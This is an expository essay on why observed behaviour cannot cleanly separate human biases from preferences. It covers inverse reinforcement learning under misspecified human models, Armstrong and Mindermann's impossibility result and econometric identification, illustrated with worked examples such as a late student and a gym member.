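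Two further tests support the same conclusion. In a separate experiment with 645 people, some choices showed no sign of error, because people felt sure of them and repeated them when asked again. In these choices, impatience declined only a tenth as strongly as in the rest. The decline also became stronger when the researchers made the questions harder by writing amounts as arithmetic, such as (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12 for $40, and giving people 25 seconds to decide.

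This account would also explain why Thaler's participants responded so little to the length of the wait. Most of the delayed payments in these experiments were hypothetical, but the researchers found the same link with errors in an experiment with 500 people and real food-delivery vouchers.

Part of the effect remained. Moving both payments six months later keeps the wait between them the same length, so any error from paying too little attention to length cancels out. Enke and colleagues found that this change still made people more patient, lowering their yearly discount rate by three to four percentage points. The equivalent change to the disguised payments made people look slightly less patient. The researchers conclude that present bias is real but much smaller than the shape of the whole curve suggests.

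That may help explain why estimates for money disagree. Researchers who infer β from how steeply people discount short delays will mistake arithmetic errors for present bias. Comparing the same choice at two distances from the present mostly avoids this problem. The experiments on unpleasant work used this second method, so arithmetic errors can't easily explain their results.

### Seeing the future less clearly

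Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson propose that people may discount because they see the future dimly. Suppose a perfectly patient person imagines how good a reward will be. What they imagine is its true value u plus a random error, and the variance of the error grows by N for each day of delay. Knowing that their guesses are unreliable, they pull them towards the value of a typical reward, which we can set at zero. If V is the variance of true values among rewards, their estimate averages

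u × V/(V + Nt) = u/(1 + kt), where k = N/V

Agents who aren't impatient at all still value rewards hyperbolically if they judge distant rewards less accurately than near ones. They change their minds as a reward comes closer because they can judge its value better. But they don't want to restrict their later choices, since those will rest on better information.

The table shows what each of these accounts implies.

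| Account | Same curve without any delay | Plans change as the date arrives | Wish to restrict later choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | No | Yes | Yes, if people foresee the bias |
| Unknown risk | No | No, if the offer still stands | No |
| Difficulty of valuing delayed sums | Yes | No | No |
| Noisy foresight | No | Yes | No |

For choices about money, most of the evidence favours the explanation that people find delayed sums hard to value. For unpleasant work, the main explanations are present bias and noisy foresight, since both imply that people will choose to do less when the day comes than they had planned. The participants had just practised the tasks, so they should have had a fair idea of how unpleasant next week's would be. Those who cut back most were also the ones who later chose to restrict their own choices, which present bias implies and noisy foresight doesn't.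 The gym experiment shows that people sometimes accept offers of such restrictions by mistake, but random mistakes would weaken this link rather than create it. Still, this evidence comes from one experiment with 80 people, and almost nobody would pay for the restriction.

One practical test is to offer people advice and see who follows it. Enke and Graeber report in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making a mistake were twice as likely as others to follow expert advice to be more patient. Their impatience probably came more from uncertainty about what waiting was worth than from wanting the money sooner.

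## How an unrecognised bias is read as a preference

Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. An observer who assumes that people know how long their work takes has to conclude something like this: the student likes losing sleep over deadlines and then missing them. Few people would draw that conclusion.

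### The late paper

Suppose the student loses 1 unit of value for each day earlier they start, because they could have spent that day on something else. A paper submitted on time is worth 30 units to them, and a late one is worth 0. The work takes 20 days, but the student believes it takes 14.

| Choice | What the student expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start 20 days ahead | 30 − 20 = 10 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
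| Start 14 days ahead | 30 − 14 = 16 | 0 − 14 = −14 |
| Don't write the paper | 0 | 0 |

The student starts 14 days ahead, expecting 16, and ends up with −14. Starting 20 days ahead would have given them 10.

Now take an observer who knows that the work takes 20 days and that each day costs 1, and who assumes the student knows this too. The observer has to find values for a punctual and a late paper that make starting 14 days ahead the best choice. It must be at least as good as not writing:

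value of a late paper − 14 ≥ 0

It must also be at least as good as starting in time:

value of a late paper − 14 ≥ value of a punctual paper − 20

So the observer must conclude that a late paper is worth at least 14, when it is actually worth 0, and that the student loses at most 6 by being late, when the actual loss is 30.

An assistant that acted on these conclusions would do harm. Suppose a colleague offers to take over enough of the work to get the paper in on time, in return for a favour that would leave the student 8 worse off. Accepting would make the student 22 better off overall, but the assistant would decline because it has inferred that being on time is worth no more than 6.

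A smaller misjudgement leads to a worse inference here. A student who believes the work takes 19 days starts 19 days ahead and is also late. The observer concludes that a late paper is worth at least 19 and that lateness lowers its value by at most 1, because the student seems to have given up finishing on time to save a single day.

An observer who only suspects a mistake learns little more about what the student wanted, because, as Shah and colleagues point out, the student may have underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

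### Why noise doesn't rescue the inference

The observer could suppose that the student made a random slip. Under noisy rationality with α = 0.1, the true rewards and correct beliefs, the probability of starting 14 days ahead is

exp(−1.4) / (exp(1) + exp(−1.4) + exp(0)) = 0.25 / (2.72 + 0.25 + 1) ≈ 0.06

A single late paper could be a slip, since a slip has a 6 per cent chance of happening. But the student makes the same misjudgement with every paper, and the chance of ten such slips in a row is less than one in a trillion. If a late paper were worth 30, the same as a punctual one, the chance of starting 14 days ahead would be 57 per cent, and the chance of doing so ten times in a row would be about 0.4 per cent. The ten late papers are therefore about four billion times more likely if the student doesn't mind lateness at all.

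Each late paper multiplies the odds in favour of the wrong conclusion by about nine. Even an observer who started with odds of a million to one in favour of the student minding lateness would favour the wrong conclusion after seven late papers.

A lower α helps only a little. Under the true rewards, starting 14 days ahead is the worst of the three options, so its probability can never exceed one third, its value under random choice. If lateness carries no penalty, it is the best option, and its probability approaches 1 as α grows. An observer who estimates α together with the rewards will therefore conclude that the student is highly rational and doesn't mind being late.

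The student's choices may also be noisy. If they choose with α = 0.1 among the options as they see them, they start 14 days ahead 57 per cent of the time, start 20 days ahead 31 per cent of the time, and don't write the paper the other 12 per cent of the time. A well-informed student who didn't mind being late at all would make each choice exactly as often. The more papers the observer sees, the closer the observer's estimate of how much the student minds being late gets to zero.

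Sometimes an observer does attribute a bias to noise, but then they learn almost nothing. In a 2017 essay, Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. Doing the work lowers her utility by 1, and the observer tries to infer how much she values finishing. Finishing sooner is slightly better, so someone who made no errors would do the task on the first day or never.

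One version of the observer assumed that Alice was rational apart from an unknown amount of noise. After she had waited for six days, it gave a very high probability that finishing wasn't worth the work to her. When she did the task on the last day, its estimate jumped back to roughly where it had started, because high noise now best explained the whole sequence. Another version allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never gave a high probability that Alice didn't care about finishing.

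### The gym member

Present bias misleads an observer in a different way. Recall the naive gym member, who pays 1 for a membership and then goes home, because exercising costs 16 at once and the benefit of 30 comes one step later. An observer who assumes exponential discounting believes that people carry out their plans. So they take it that this person bought the membership intending to go home. If going home is worth 0, the two choices imply

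reward of buying ≥ 0

reward of exercising + γ × reward of the benefits ≤ 0

The observer must conclude that buying a membership is pleasant in itself, or at least costs nothing, and that the benefits of exercise don't justify the effort. If they assume γ = 0.9 and know that the benefits are worth 30, they will infer that exercising has a disutility of at least 27.

A different discount factor can't explain this behaviour, since no exponential discounter with the true rewards would buy the membership and then go home. Noise is also an unlikely explanation, at least if the member goes home every time. With γ = 0.9 and the true rewards, exercising is worth 11 to someone at the gym door. At α = 0.1 they would go home a quarter of the time, so the chance of going home on ten visits in a row is about one in a million.

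An assistant that learned from this member would renew the membership every year and never suggest a visit.

The observer will also misread a sophisticated member. This person refuses an ordinary membership but buys one that costs the same and charges them 2 for not turning up, and then exercises. Someone who discounts exponentially and planned to exercise would find the two memberships equally good, because they would never pay the charge. The observer can explain the choice only by supposing that this person enjoys the threat of a fine.

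### Blaming the wrong bias

An observer who knows that people are biased still has to pick the right bias. Shah and colleagues consider an observer who attributes the student's lateness to hyperbolic discounting, and who might then infer that the student enjoys the long nights of writing. A machine acting on that inference could delete the unfinished paper so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

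Hyperbolic discounting can explain why the student didn't start 20 days ahead, but not why they started 14 days ahead. A discounter with correct beliefs would have known that the paper was going to be late, and a late paper is worth nothing. The observer therefore needs some other reward to explain the work.

That reward could be the late paper, but a steep discounter gives it very little weight. With k = 1 per day, 14 days of work at a cost of 1 each feel like

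1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/14 ≈ 3.25

A paper finished 20 days after the start gets a weight of only 1/21, so it would have to be worth at least 68 to justify the effort, more than twice the true value of a paper finished on time. If the student enjoys writing, however, the reward comes on the same night, and the observer does not have to assume such an extreme value.

Misdiagnosing the bias also leads to the wrong remedy. Suppose a supervisor thinks the student is present-biased and announces a penalty of 10 for late papers. The student expects to be on time, so they change nothing and end up with −24 instead of −14. If the supervisor had told them that such papers take 20 days, they would have started earlier and gained 10. The gym member already knows how much effort exercise takes, so information changes nothing, but a charge of 2 for staying away is enough to make them exercise.

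### Good predictions and bad help

Mistakes like these can go unnoticed through a lot of testing, because a wrong model may predict behaviour very well. The noisy student starts 14 days ahead for 57 per cent of papers, and an observer who thinks the student doesn't mind being late predicts exactly that. The predictions fail once somebody shows the student how long such papers take. The observer assumed the student already knew, and so expects no change, but the student now starts 20 days ahead for 69 per cent of papers, up from 31 per cent, and 14 days ahead for only 6 per cent.

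Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but slight errors about how the task leads to the goal might push its accuracy below 99 per cent. Someone who picks the more accurate model may therefore pick the wrong one. If a shortcut to the goal appears, the person will take it, but the wrong model will predict that they keep doing the boring task.

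One could reply that real behaviour contains more clues. People read differently when studying for an exam than when reading for pleasure, and a model that includes the exam should predict those differences better. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not certain. They note that linguists had good reasons to think sentences have a tree structure, yet language models that treated text as a plain sequence predicted the next word better.

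The available records make the problem worse. Companies have many short records of different people but few long records of one person, and the long ones leave things out. A log of someone's web use may show months of reading course notes but not the exam the person was studying for.

Predicting behaviour more accurately, even in new situations, doesn't always correct a mistake about someone's preferences. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker who would go on smoking even if a fully effective treatment were available, perhaps because he denies the risks or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that he values smoking would predict this correctly but could still be false.

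### How small an error can ruin the inference

All these examples use errors large enough to change what people do. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines more generally how wrong an observer's assumptions can be before the inferred rewards become misleading. It works out which mistakes the standard models of behaviour tolerate if the observer has unlimited data. The looser of its two criteria requires the inferred reward function to have the same best policies as the true one, while the stricter requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

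An observer who assumes perfect rationality needs that assumption to be exactly right. An assumption of noisy rationality is accurate enough whenever people take every action at least occasionally and the best one most often, even if their choices don't follow the Boltzmann formula. A student who usually starts 20 days ahead and occasionally starts late, for whatever reason, meets this condition. A student who believes 14 days is enough fails it, because the choice they make most often is not the best one.

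Under the stricter standard, a noisy-rationality model can have the wrong α, but it must otherwise describe correctly how people choose. A wrong α is harmless because it changes only the scale of the inferred values and not their order, as in the tea example.

Even a wrong α can matter if the observer already knows some of the values. Suppose the student has correct beliefs and α = 0.1, but the observer assumes α = 0.05 and knows that the student values a day at 1. The observer will infer that a punctual paper is worth 40 and a late one −14, a difference of 54 when the true difference is 30. The observer still ranks the three options correctly, but an assistant that relied on these figures might use time and effort that the student values at 50 to prevent a loss of 30.

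None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong assumptions about what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2022) presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would lead to nearly correct rewards, but left the question for later work. They returned to it in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), measuring the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (both rank all policies in the same order) to 1 (one order is the reverse of the other). Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They proved that if the observer's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

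The reason is that some rewards cancel out at one discount factor but not at another. Suppose the observer assumes γ = 0.9, and one of two routes might contain a pleasure of 900 followed one step later by a pain of 1,000. Under the observer's assumption, the pair is worth

900 − 0.9 × 1,000 = 0

The pair has no effect on behaviour, so the observer can't tell whether it is there. But if the person's discount factor is really 0.89, the pair adds 10 to the value of the route, enough to reverse a mild preference for the other route. If the observer is wrong about the discount factor by only 0.001, a pair ten times as large has the same effect.

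Small errors about what actions lead to can do similar damage. Suppose an action succeeds half the time. If success is worth 1,000 and failure −990, the action is worth 5 on average, and it is still worth 5 if the two values are swapped. But if the action actually succeeds 51 per cent of the time, it is worth 24.9 with the original values and −14.9 with the swapped ones. The planning fallacy causes this kind of error because the student and the observer disagree about what will happen if the student starts 14 days ahead.

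These rewards are strange, since hardly anyone loves the first half of a journey and hates the second half so that the two almost exactly cancel. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case, so one pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. An observer who could rule out the strange ones might do much better. In their earlier paper, they mention an extreme case in which only a single event carries any reward. The discount factor then doesn't affect which policies are best, so a mistake about it does no harm. But the observer has to be sure that the true reward function isn't among those ruled out.

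Skalse and Abate also proved that small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards. For example, it would take an enormous number of observations to distinguish someone who chooses tea over coffee 50.1 per cent of the time, and so prefers tea, from someone who chooses it 49.9 per cent of the time, and so prefers coffee. This example is less worrying than it sounds, because the distance measure ignores how strong a preference is, and people this close to indifference lose very little if they get the wrong drink.

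### When the damage is small

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) gives more reason for hope, although its worst case is also bad. If people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a tiny difference between their real and assumed behaviour can lead to a huge error in the inferred reward. But the proof requires a person with an extra inclination towards exactly the actions that the observer happened to record, which is unlikely in practice.

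Under a further assumption, they proved a limit on the error:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the person's real choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and is 0 if they are the same. The constant c describes how sharply the logarithm of each choice's probability curves downwards as the reward changes. The assumption is that c is above zero, which roughly means that once raising a reward starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this assumption, but Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

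They derived limits on the divergence for false beliefs about what actions lead to and for excessive impatience. These limits shrink in proportion to the size of the bias, so a more accurate model of people gives a tighter limit. But the limits can be very loose. With two actions and rewards between −1 and 1, an observer who assumes a discount factor of γ = 0.9 when the truth is 0.8 gets a limit of 20. For comparison, someone who chooses tea 90 per cent of the time has a divergence of only about 1.8 from a model in which they choose it 10 per cent of the time.

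In experiments by Hong and colleagues, the errors in inferred values were much smaller than such limits allow. The first set used simulated people on a grid, who could head for a distant goal or stop at a nearer place with a reward of 1. Some underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were too impatient. The researchers inferred the value of the goal assuming these people were noisily rational. Small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred value.

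They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these players, then tried to infer the pad's position using a series of models of the player, ranging from a nearly perfect player to the program that imitated the real ones. The inferred position was more accurate when the model was closer to the real players, and small flaws in the model never led to disastrous errors.

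These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's because the two groups set different tasks. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function, while Hong and colleagues assume the data single out one reward function and, in each experiment, infer a single number. In the Lunar Lander task, that number was the position of the landing pad. An observer who misreads a crash may infer the wrong position, but can't conclude that the player enjoys crashing, because no pad position represents that preference.

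Inferring only one number isn't always safe, though. Suppose the student's observer correctly assumes that a late paper is worth 0 and estimates only the value of a punctual one. Lowering that value makes starting 14 days ahead more probable. If the student keeps starting that late, the estimate will fall to the lowest value the observer allows.

The damage also depends on how suddenly the consequences change. In the original example, starting one day too late turns certain success into certain failure, so a misjudgement of one day is not a small error about what the action leads to. Suppose instead that the work varies from paper to paper, following a normal distribution with an average of 20 days and a standard deviation of 5. Each extra day of head start still costs 1, but now it only reduces the chance of being late. The best starting day is the one at which

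cost of lateness × reduction in the chance of being late from one more day = 1

If the penalty for lateness is 30, a student with correct beliefs starts between 26 and 27 days ahead. A student who thinks the average is 19 days starts one day later than that, and the observer infers a penalty of about 23.5. A student who thinks the average is 14 days starts six days later than the student with correct beliefs, and the observer infers a penalty of about 12.6. Both estimates are too low, but now a smaller misjudgement leads to a smaller error.

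Newer work mostly keeps the assumption of noisy rationality. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reports its uncertainty about each reward. In tests on 100 simulated grids with experts who followed the Boltzmann formula, the method's 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward 90 per cent of the time, so its uncertainty was well calibrated for people who choose this way. But the method treats the formula as certain. An observer who made the same assumption about the student could report a narrow interval around the wrong value.

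Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who chooses the conditions under which to watch an expert, so as to infer rewards that also hold under other conditions. If the observer knows how rational the expert is (α), the loss from acting on the inferred rewards shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds of watching. Villin and colleagues report that the guarantees still hold if the observer has α wrong, but with an additional error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal behaviour.

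The additional error is small for experts who make only slight mistakes, but larger for the student, who ends up with −14 when they could have had 10. It depends on how badly the expert chooses, so watching the student write more papers probably wouldn't remove it.

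## Why behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference

Most of the observers in the last section went wrong because they started from a false assumption about how people choose. But in a paper presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an observer who assumes nothing can't infer the planner and the reward function together from what a person does, however long the observer watches.

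### Any reward function fits any behaviour

In their setting, the observer already knows the person's whole policy and what each action leads to. More watching would add nothing, because the observer can already predict everything the person does. The only remaining task is to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

A short proof shows that behaviour alone cannot separate a bias from a preference. For any reward function, we can define a planner that ignores it and always produces the person's policy. Together, that planner and reward function explain everything the person does. Since the reward function was arbitrary, behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. It also rules out very few planners, only those that could not produce the policy from any reward function.

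Armstrong and Mindermann describe three absurd explanations that fit any behaviour. The table applies them to the late student, who needs 20 days to write a paper but starts 14 days before the deadline, and adds two sensible explanations.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and follows a fixed list of actions | 0 for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else |
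| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the student does, 0 for anything else |
| Plans well but believes the work takes 14 days | 30 for a punctual paper, 0 for a late one |
| Plans well and knows the work takes 20 days | 30 for a paper, punctual or late |

In the top three rows, the student wants nothing, gets exactly what they want, or always gets the worst available outcome. Anyone could rule these out by hand. The choice between the last two rows matters more, and the student's behaviour is the same in both.

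Inverse reinforcement learning has milder ambiguities too, such as the scale of the rewards. Some disappear if the observer can watch a rational person under different conditions. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the rewards up to a constant. Adding environments doesn't help when the planner is unknown, because the planner described above can produce any behaviour in any number of them.

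Bayesian inference runs into the same obstacle, because the probability of the behaviour under a given reward function depends on the planner:

P(behaviour | reward function) = sum over all planners of P(behaviour | reward function, planner) × P(planner)

The observer cannot calculate the sum without first assigning each planner a prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that we cannot derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

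### How badly an assistant could do

The *regret* of a policy is how far it falls short of the best available policy. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Tom Everitt and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that whatever an assistant does, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Under the reward function with the widest gap between the best and worst policies, the assistant's policy falls short of the best by some part of that gap. Reversing the sign of every reward swaps the best and worst policies, so the assistant's policy then falls short by the rest of the gap. The two shortfalls add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them must be at least half of it.

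Suppose an assistant can order cigarettes or nicotine patches for the smoker, and the right order is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. Committing to either one could turn out 2 worse than the right order. Tossing a coin is 1 worse on average, whatever the smoker wants, and no other method has a better worst case.

This describes the worst case, so it doesn't mean assistants will usually do badly. An assistant that was 90 per cent sure the smoker wanted to quit would order patches and expect to lose only 0.2, but it couldn't have become that confident from the smoking alone.

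### Whether simplicity can decide

Many theories fit any set of data, so scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Theorems like the one above, known as *No Free Lunch* theorems, generally no longer apply once the learner does the same. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that a preference for simplicity isn't enough here. They measure an explanation's complexity by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

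The simplest explanation of the student's behaviour is the one with the shortest program. Adding a short instruction that applies its planner to its reward function turns that program into one for the student's policy. A few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd explanations. For the second, those lines only need to give a reward of 1 to any action that follows the policy. So each absurd explanation is at most a few lines longer than the simplest one.

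Two changes also turn the true explanation into one with the opposite meaning. If we reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs back before it plans, the student's behaviour stays the same. The new explanation is only a few lines longer, but in it the student hates handing in papers on time and plans against their own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is much more complex than the absurd ones. Their reason is that it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. For example, thinking about an arbitrary number raises or lowers the price people then offer for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include how far each price is from what the goods are really worth to the person. The absurd explanations contain no such details. Armstrong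 and Mindermann add that people's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order of questions, and that thousands of years of study haven't produced a simple rule.

This part of the argument is weak. The true explanation is complex, but so is the student's behaviour, and the shortest description of that behaviour may be that the student wants to finish on time and underestimates the work. An explanation can contain more information than a description of the behaviour without being longer. The laws of planetary motion are shorter than a table of the planets' positions, and we can also use them to work out where the planets would be if the sun were heavier. If human behaviour is like this, the true explanation could be the simplest, and the absurd ones slightly longer because someone has to construct them from the behaviour.

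How much that would help depends on what "slightly" means. Under the usual preference for simplicity, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability. An absurd explanation that is 20 bits longer than the true one is about a million times less probable, but one that is 2 bits longer is only four times less probable. Observation can't change these odds, because the absurd explanation and the true one both fit the behaviour perfectly.

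The number of bits depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim would be false in a language designed to express the true explanation as a single character. They therefore limit it to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". Designing a language to favour the true explanation would require already knowing that explanation.

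The version with reversed signs is harder to dismiss because it has almost the same structure as the true explanation. The true one is not guaranteed to be shorter, since a program that minimises a quantity can be just as short as one that maximises it. Even if human behaviour is best described in terms of wishes and mistakes, simplicity may not be enough to tell which outcomes a person wants and which they want to avoid.

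Physics has a similar ambiguity. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with a single law that lists every event that ever happens, and both versions would predict those events equally well. But an assistant takes the reward function out of the explanation of a person's behaviour and acts on it without the planner, so it matters a great deal how the explanation divides the two.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. If only the reward function has to be simple, the simplest is one that gives 0 for everything. If only the planner has to be simple, few planners are simpler than one that picks the highest immediate reward. Requiring both to be about equally complex excludes the three absurd explanations, but not a mixture that uses the first in some situations and the second in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann considered counting a program's running time as well as its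 length, and found that the absurd explanations can still do well.

Armstrong and Mindermann have therefore given good reasons to doubt that choosing the simplest explanation will yield the right one, but they haven't shown that it won't.

### Unlimited data and computing power

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described the same difficulty in a 2015 essay. He imagined having a table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and a computer with unlimited speed and memory. The task is to use these to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano called this the *easy goal inference problem*, because it leaves out all the practical difficulties, and considered it wide open.

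Better prediction doesn't separate biases from preferences, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces the person's mistakes too. Its accuracy doesn't show which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to correct. That requires a model of the person's errors, which is why Christiano writes that this model "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair".

He thought a simple model of errors was good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. He also said that a better understanding of the brain might show the question to be badly posed. If one asks what evolution shaped the brain to achieve, the most likely answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone wants an assistant to pursue.

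### How people judge one another's mistakes

People seem able to tell each other's mistakes from their preferences, which the theorem implies is impossible from behaviour alone. Almost everyone would agree that Sam, who ate a spoonful of wasabi thinking it was avocado, made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too. If people often agree about each other's mistakes, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which reward functions are likely.

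This reply is in some tension with their earlier point that judgements of rationality vary between cultures. The two are compatible if people agree about clear cases such as Sam's and disagree about harder ones, but then shared assumptions will help least in the harder cases, where an observer most needs help. Agreement also doesn't show that the assumptions are right, since the outside observers in the jigsaw study tended to make the same mistake about how long the puzzle would take.

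Looking inside the person's head might help. In an example from the paper, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a very strong hand, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. She may want to win money and have calculated that Bob probably doesn't have them. Or she may want to please Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident manner that he does. The two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call.

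If someone could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program, the steps would show whether she was calculating odds or reading Bob's face, and whether she called because she expected to win or to lose. But the reader would have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning, and human brains don't even have labels. An observer could also watch Alice play when she knows Bob's cards, but any conclusion drawn from this assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

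The same ambiguity affects advertising. A system that shows people manipulative advertisements may infer from their purchases that they like the product. But they could have made the same purchases if the advertisements had interfered with their judgement without changing their preferences.

Even a modest assumption can narrow the possibilities. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that the observer knows an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best. Watching more people then often shrinks the set of possible reward functions and never enlarges it. The late student's shortfall was 24. An observer who allows for a shortfall of up to 24 can conclude that lateness lowers the student's reward by at most 30, which is the true figure. One who allows for only 5 will conclude that it lowers the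 reward by at most 11, and the student's behaviour doesn't show which allowance is right.

### Knowing the bias but not the reward

Knowing exactly how a person discounts the future solves a large part of the problem, and Skalse and Abate (2025) worked out what remains uncertain. They assume that the observer has unlimited data and knows the person's discount function, what every action leads to, and whether the person is naive or sophisticated. They also assume that the person chooses noisily, following the Boltzmann formula with a known α, and that the situation can last only a limited number of steps, because otherwise the hyperbolic weights (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on) would add up to infinity.

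Under these assumptions, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour exactly when, in each situation, the difference between the values they give an action is the same for every available action. Skalse and Abate prove this for sophisticated people in their Theorem 6 and for naive people in Theorem 7. This result extends the tea and coffee example, in which choices revealed only the difference between two values. But in a sequence of choices, changing the value of a later situation also affects earlier ones, so the rewards in those earlier situations have to change to compensate.

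The gym example shows how misleading this can be. The member discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, and the observer knows it. For each kind of member, the table gives the true rewards and a different set of rewards that leads to the same behaviour.

| Action or outcome | True reward | Alternative if naive | Alternative if sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a membership | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 | −1 |
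| Benefits of exercise | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the gym door, exercising is worth −1 under the true rewards and under both alternatives, so the member is equally likely to go home in all three cases. At the start, buying is worth 1 to a naive person and −1 to a sophisticated person under either set of rewards. Even an observer who knows the member's bias can't tell whether the member values the benefits of exercise at 30 or at 0.

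If the member discounted exponentially instead of hyperbolically, with γ = 0.9, the three sets of rewards would lead to different behaviour. With the true rewards, the member would buy the membership and exercise. With the first alternative, they would buy it and go home, and with the second, they wouldn't buy it. An assistant therefore can't infer from the biased behaviour what the member would do without the bias.

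Skalse and Abate show that this problem is very common. Their Theorem 9 applies to any two discount functions that weight the next step differently relative to the present one. For example, hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 gives the next step 1/2 the weight of the present one, while exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 gives it 0.9. The only other condition is that the person can influence the chance of reaching at least one later situation, which is true of almost any real problem. Under these conditions, for every reward function there is another that leads to the same behaviour under the first discount function but different behaviour under the second.

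Theorem 8 also covers discount functions that agree at first and differ later. For example, hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 and exponential discounting with γ = 0.5 both give the next step a weight of 1/2, but the step after that gets 1/3 under hyperbolic discounting and 1/4 under exponential. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the problem occurs in some environment, not in almost all of them. Both theorems also apply to resolute people, for whom Skalse and Abate have no exact description of what remains uncertain.

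These results show only that a misleading alternative exists, not that it is plausible. If the observer also knows that going home is always worth 0 and that the benefits are worth 30, then exercising must be worth −1 − 15 = −16, and the naive member's purchase must be worth 1 − (30/3 − 16/2) = −1. With one known reward in each situation, the observer can work out all the others.

### Rewards, beliefs and discounting in econometrics

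Economists use the same device, known as an *anchor action*. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards that still fit the behaviour perfectly. To show how easy a perfect fit is, they set the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. For the tea drinker, this gives tea a reward of ln(0.8) = −0.22 and coffee a reward of ln(0.2) = −1.61. The difference is 1.39, as before. This method is a noisy version of assuming that people find whatever they do rewarding, and it predicts behaviour badly once circumstances change.

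The problem is much larger when the person's beliefs and discount factor are also unknown. With ten situations and two actions, the observer learns only ten probabilities from behaviour, one for each situation, but the rewards, the discount factor, and the person's beliefs about where each action leads come to about 200 unknown numbers.

A small example shows how the three get mixed up. Someone who is offered a flu jab accepts half the time. The jab is unpleasant now and, if it works, brings a benefit worth 10 one step later. Since accepting and refusing are equally likely, the two must be equally good:

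unpleasantness of the jab = weight of the next step × believed chance that it works × 10

If this person has a discount factor of 0.9 and is sure the jab works, its unpleasantness must be 9. If they are also present-biased, with β = 0.5, the weight on the future benefit falls to 0.45 and the unpleasantness to 4.5. The unpleasantness is also 4.5 if they aren't present-biased but believe the jab has only a 50 per cent chance of working. So the same choices could come from a strong dislike of needles, or from a milder dislike combined with either present bias or doubt that the jab works.

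John Rust proved in 1994 that choices alone can't determine the discount factor, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar extended the result in 2002. Some set of rewards fits the choices perfectly whatever discount factor the observer assumes. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) proved the same for sophisticated people with present bias. Any combination of β and δ fits if the observer can choose the rewards freely. Researchers therefore often assume a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95.

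### Changing the future but not the present

A better solution is to change the future reward without changing the present one. Suppose an insurer promises everyone who has the jab a bonus worth 2, paid one step later. The bonus doesn't make the needle any less unpleasant, so people's response to it shows how much weight they give to the next step. The table gives the response for α = 1 and how likely each person would say the jab is to work.

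| Explanation | Accepts the jab without a bonus | Accepts with a bonus | Stated chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike of needles | 50% | 86% | 100% |
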